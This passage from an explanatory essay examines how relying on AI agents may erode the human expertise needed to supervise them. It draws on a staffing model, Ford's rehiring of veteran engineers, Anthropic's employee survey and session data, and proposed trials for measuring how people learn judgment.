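For six years, juniors hired under the old policy keep qualifying, so the number of seniors stays the same. By the end of year six, the firm is paying 30 fewer juniors. Managers who judged the rule on these six years would see a large saving and no shortage. In year seven, only three juniors qualify while eight seniors leave, and by the end of year twelve 70 seniors remain.

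The firm cannot repair this quickly. If it resumes hiring eight juniors a year after year twelve, none of them qualifies until year nineteen. By then the number of seniors has fallen to 40, and it stays there because eight arrivals only replace eight departures. Even if the firm resumes hiring eight a year as soon as it loses its first five seniors, the number still falls to 65. These figures assume that eight seniors leave every year, however few remain. If 8% leave each year instead, about 75 remain after year twelve, and the number eventually settles at around 38 if the firm keeps hiring three juniors a year.

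The number of juniors is a much earlier warning sign than the number of seniors, since it has fallen by almost a third after three years. But it doesn't measure how much those juniors learn. If the three who qualify each year have mostly approved agents' work, the firm may have 70 people with senior titles but fewer who can spot a serious mistake.

A single firm could hire experienced people from its rivals, but that stops working if the rivals have also cut junior hiring. Some of the companies furthest ahead with agents have done so. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell by two thirds. Catalini and colleagues expect the resulting loss of apprenticeships to make checking agents' work more expensive across the economy.

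### What Ford had to buy back

Ford has already paid to recover expertise it had neglected. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the carmaker hired the 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. They train younger staff, reprogram AI tools that were not working well, and run compulsory weekly reviews to find design faults before the designs reach a factory.

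Ford disclosed the hiring in June 2026. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by giving AI its design requirements. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* adds that many experienced engineers had left before Ford preserved what they knew, which limited what its AI could detect.

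A design requirement might specify how much heat a hose must withstand. An engineer who has worked on several generations of a car may also know that mechanics tend to twist that hose when replacing the part next to it. Nobody would think to write this down until somebody asked why the hoses were failing, and by then the engineer might have retired.

Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, but the veterans were only part of the reason. Ford (2026) says there were roughly 300 of them, and it also credits a reorganization, earlier work with suppliers, more software testing and the replacement of about two thirds of its senior industrial leaders. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America, although recalls partly reflect cars it designed years ago.

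Ford still uses AI cameras in 33 plants to check things like hose connections, and it told Rogelberg that AI was very important to its improvement. It seems to have concluded that the tools work better when experienced engineers help design and correct them.

Ford's recovery is encouraging, but it depended on engineers whom Ford and its suppliers had trained decades earlier. The firm in the staffing example could not do the same. It is short 30 seniors because nobody trained them, so it cannot find them among retirees or at suppliers.

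### Supervising with skills that fade

Software engineers noticed early that they might lose the skills they need to supervise agents. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. One employee worried more about losing the skills to supervise AI than about being able to work without it.

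Several people described learning that used to happen by accident. An engineer who hunts for a difficult error reads a lot of code unrelated to it and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude can find the error for her and save her an afternoon, but next time she may know less about what else a proposed fix could break.

A security engineer recalled Claude suggesting something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior might, and it took experience to see the danger. One senior engineer said he was less worried about his skills than he would be if he were earlier in his career, because he had learned what good answers look like by doing the work the hard way.

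Claude has also taken over some of the teaching. One employee sent it 80% to 90% of the questions that might once have gone to colleagues. Another was sad that juniors came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster. He may be right, but a senior who hears fewer of their questions has fewer chances to notice what they have misunderstood.

Some engineers were not worried. One admitted that his skills were fading but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". Others did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice. The Norwegian results slightly support the first engineer's claim that faded skills can return, although finding polyps is very different from understanding a large piece of software. His claim also doesn't apply to juniors, who would have no earlier skill to recover.

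The survey measured opinions rather than ability. Responses were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The survey also describes an early stage of working with agents, since more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

### The case that judgment will survive

Programmers have given up skills before without losing control of their programs. They once managed a computer's memory by hand, but most now leave this to programming languages and no longer understand it in depth. Agents could be the next step, with people deciding what code should do instead of writing it. The comparison is imperfect, because a programming language follows fixed rules, while an agent may interpret the same request differently on two occasions. Still, a good supervisor may not need every skill that the agent has replaced.

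Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this view with data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached "verified success" 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. Knowledge of the subject made a much larger difference than occupation did.

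| Outcome | Novices in the subject | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

By this measure, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules a program must enforce and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and deeper expertise added little. Perhaps companies need competent supervisors more than deep experts. If three years of training were enough, the firm in the staffing example would notice its shortage sooner and could fix it in half the time.

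The study has two limitations. First, Claude judged both how expert people were and whether they had succeeded, and it judged success partly by whether they said they were satisfied. A novice who misses a mistake may say she is satisfied, so the real benefit of expertise could be larger than the study found. Second, the sessions took place between October 2025 and April 2026, so most of the experts must have learned their subjects before agents could do much of the work. Anthropic has good evidence that knowing a subject helps people direct agents, but the study does not show that people learn a subject by directing agents.

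Human judgment might still survive. A junior who handles 50 insurance claims a year by hand could direct agents through 500 and see many more unusual ones. If she had to predict the right decision before seeing the agent's, and later found out who was right, she might learn faster than her predecessors. In Norway, the less experienced doctors studied were no worse at finding polyps after a period of working with AI. Someone who just approves 500 claims gets none of this practice, so the outcome probably depends on how companies organize the work.

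The firm may also need fewer experts as agents improve. If the senior time it needs falls by 3% a year, about 70 seniors will be enough after twelve years. But if its agents' output triples over the same period, each of those 70 seniors will have to cover more than four times as much work. The firm has to decide now how many juniors to hire, six years before it learns which case is closer to the truth.

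### What would settle the question

A large company could test whether people learn judgment by directing agents. It would randomly assign new hires to do the work by hand for their first two years, to direct agents from the start, or to direct agents but commit to their own answer first. Each year, it would measure what share of the errors planted in unfamiliar work each person could find without using AI. If scores have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, around 35 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

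The errors should include rare and expensive ones, because a trainee who catches common mistakes can still miss one that ruins a client. The company should also give the test to an agent that didn't do the work. If that agent consistently found errors that even the best-trained people missed, preserving human skill would improve accuracy less, though the company might still want people who could understand and stop its agents.

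For experienced staff, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would spend one period with AI and one without, in random order. Such a trial should measure how well doctors work without AI, both on days between AI sessions and after a long break, to help distinguish a bad habit from a lost skill. It should also count dangerous growths separately from harmless ones.

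Economists could learn more about hiring from companies that introduce AI-first rules in different departments at different times, especially if the order is random. They would also need to track the young people who were not hired. If most of them learn the same work elsewhere, the economy loses much less expertise than one company's records suggest.

The trial of new hires would take about six years to produce full results, because the training takes that long. A company that cuts junior hiring while it waits could get the results just as its first shortage of seniors appears.
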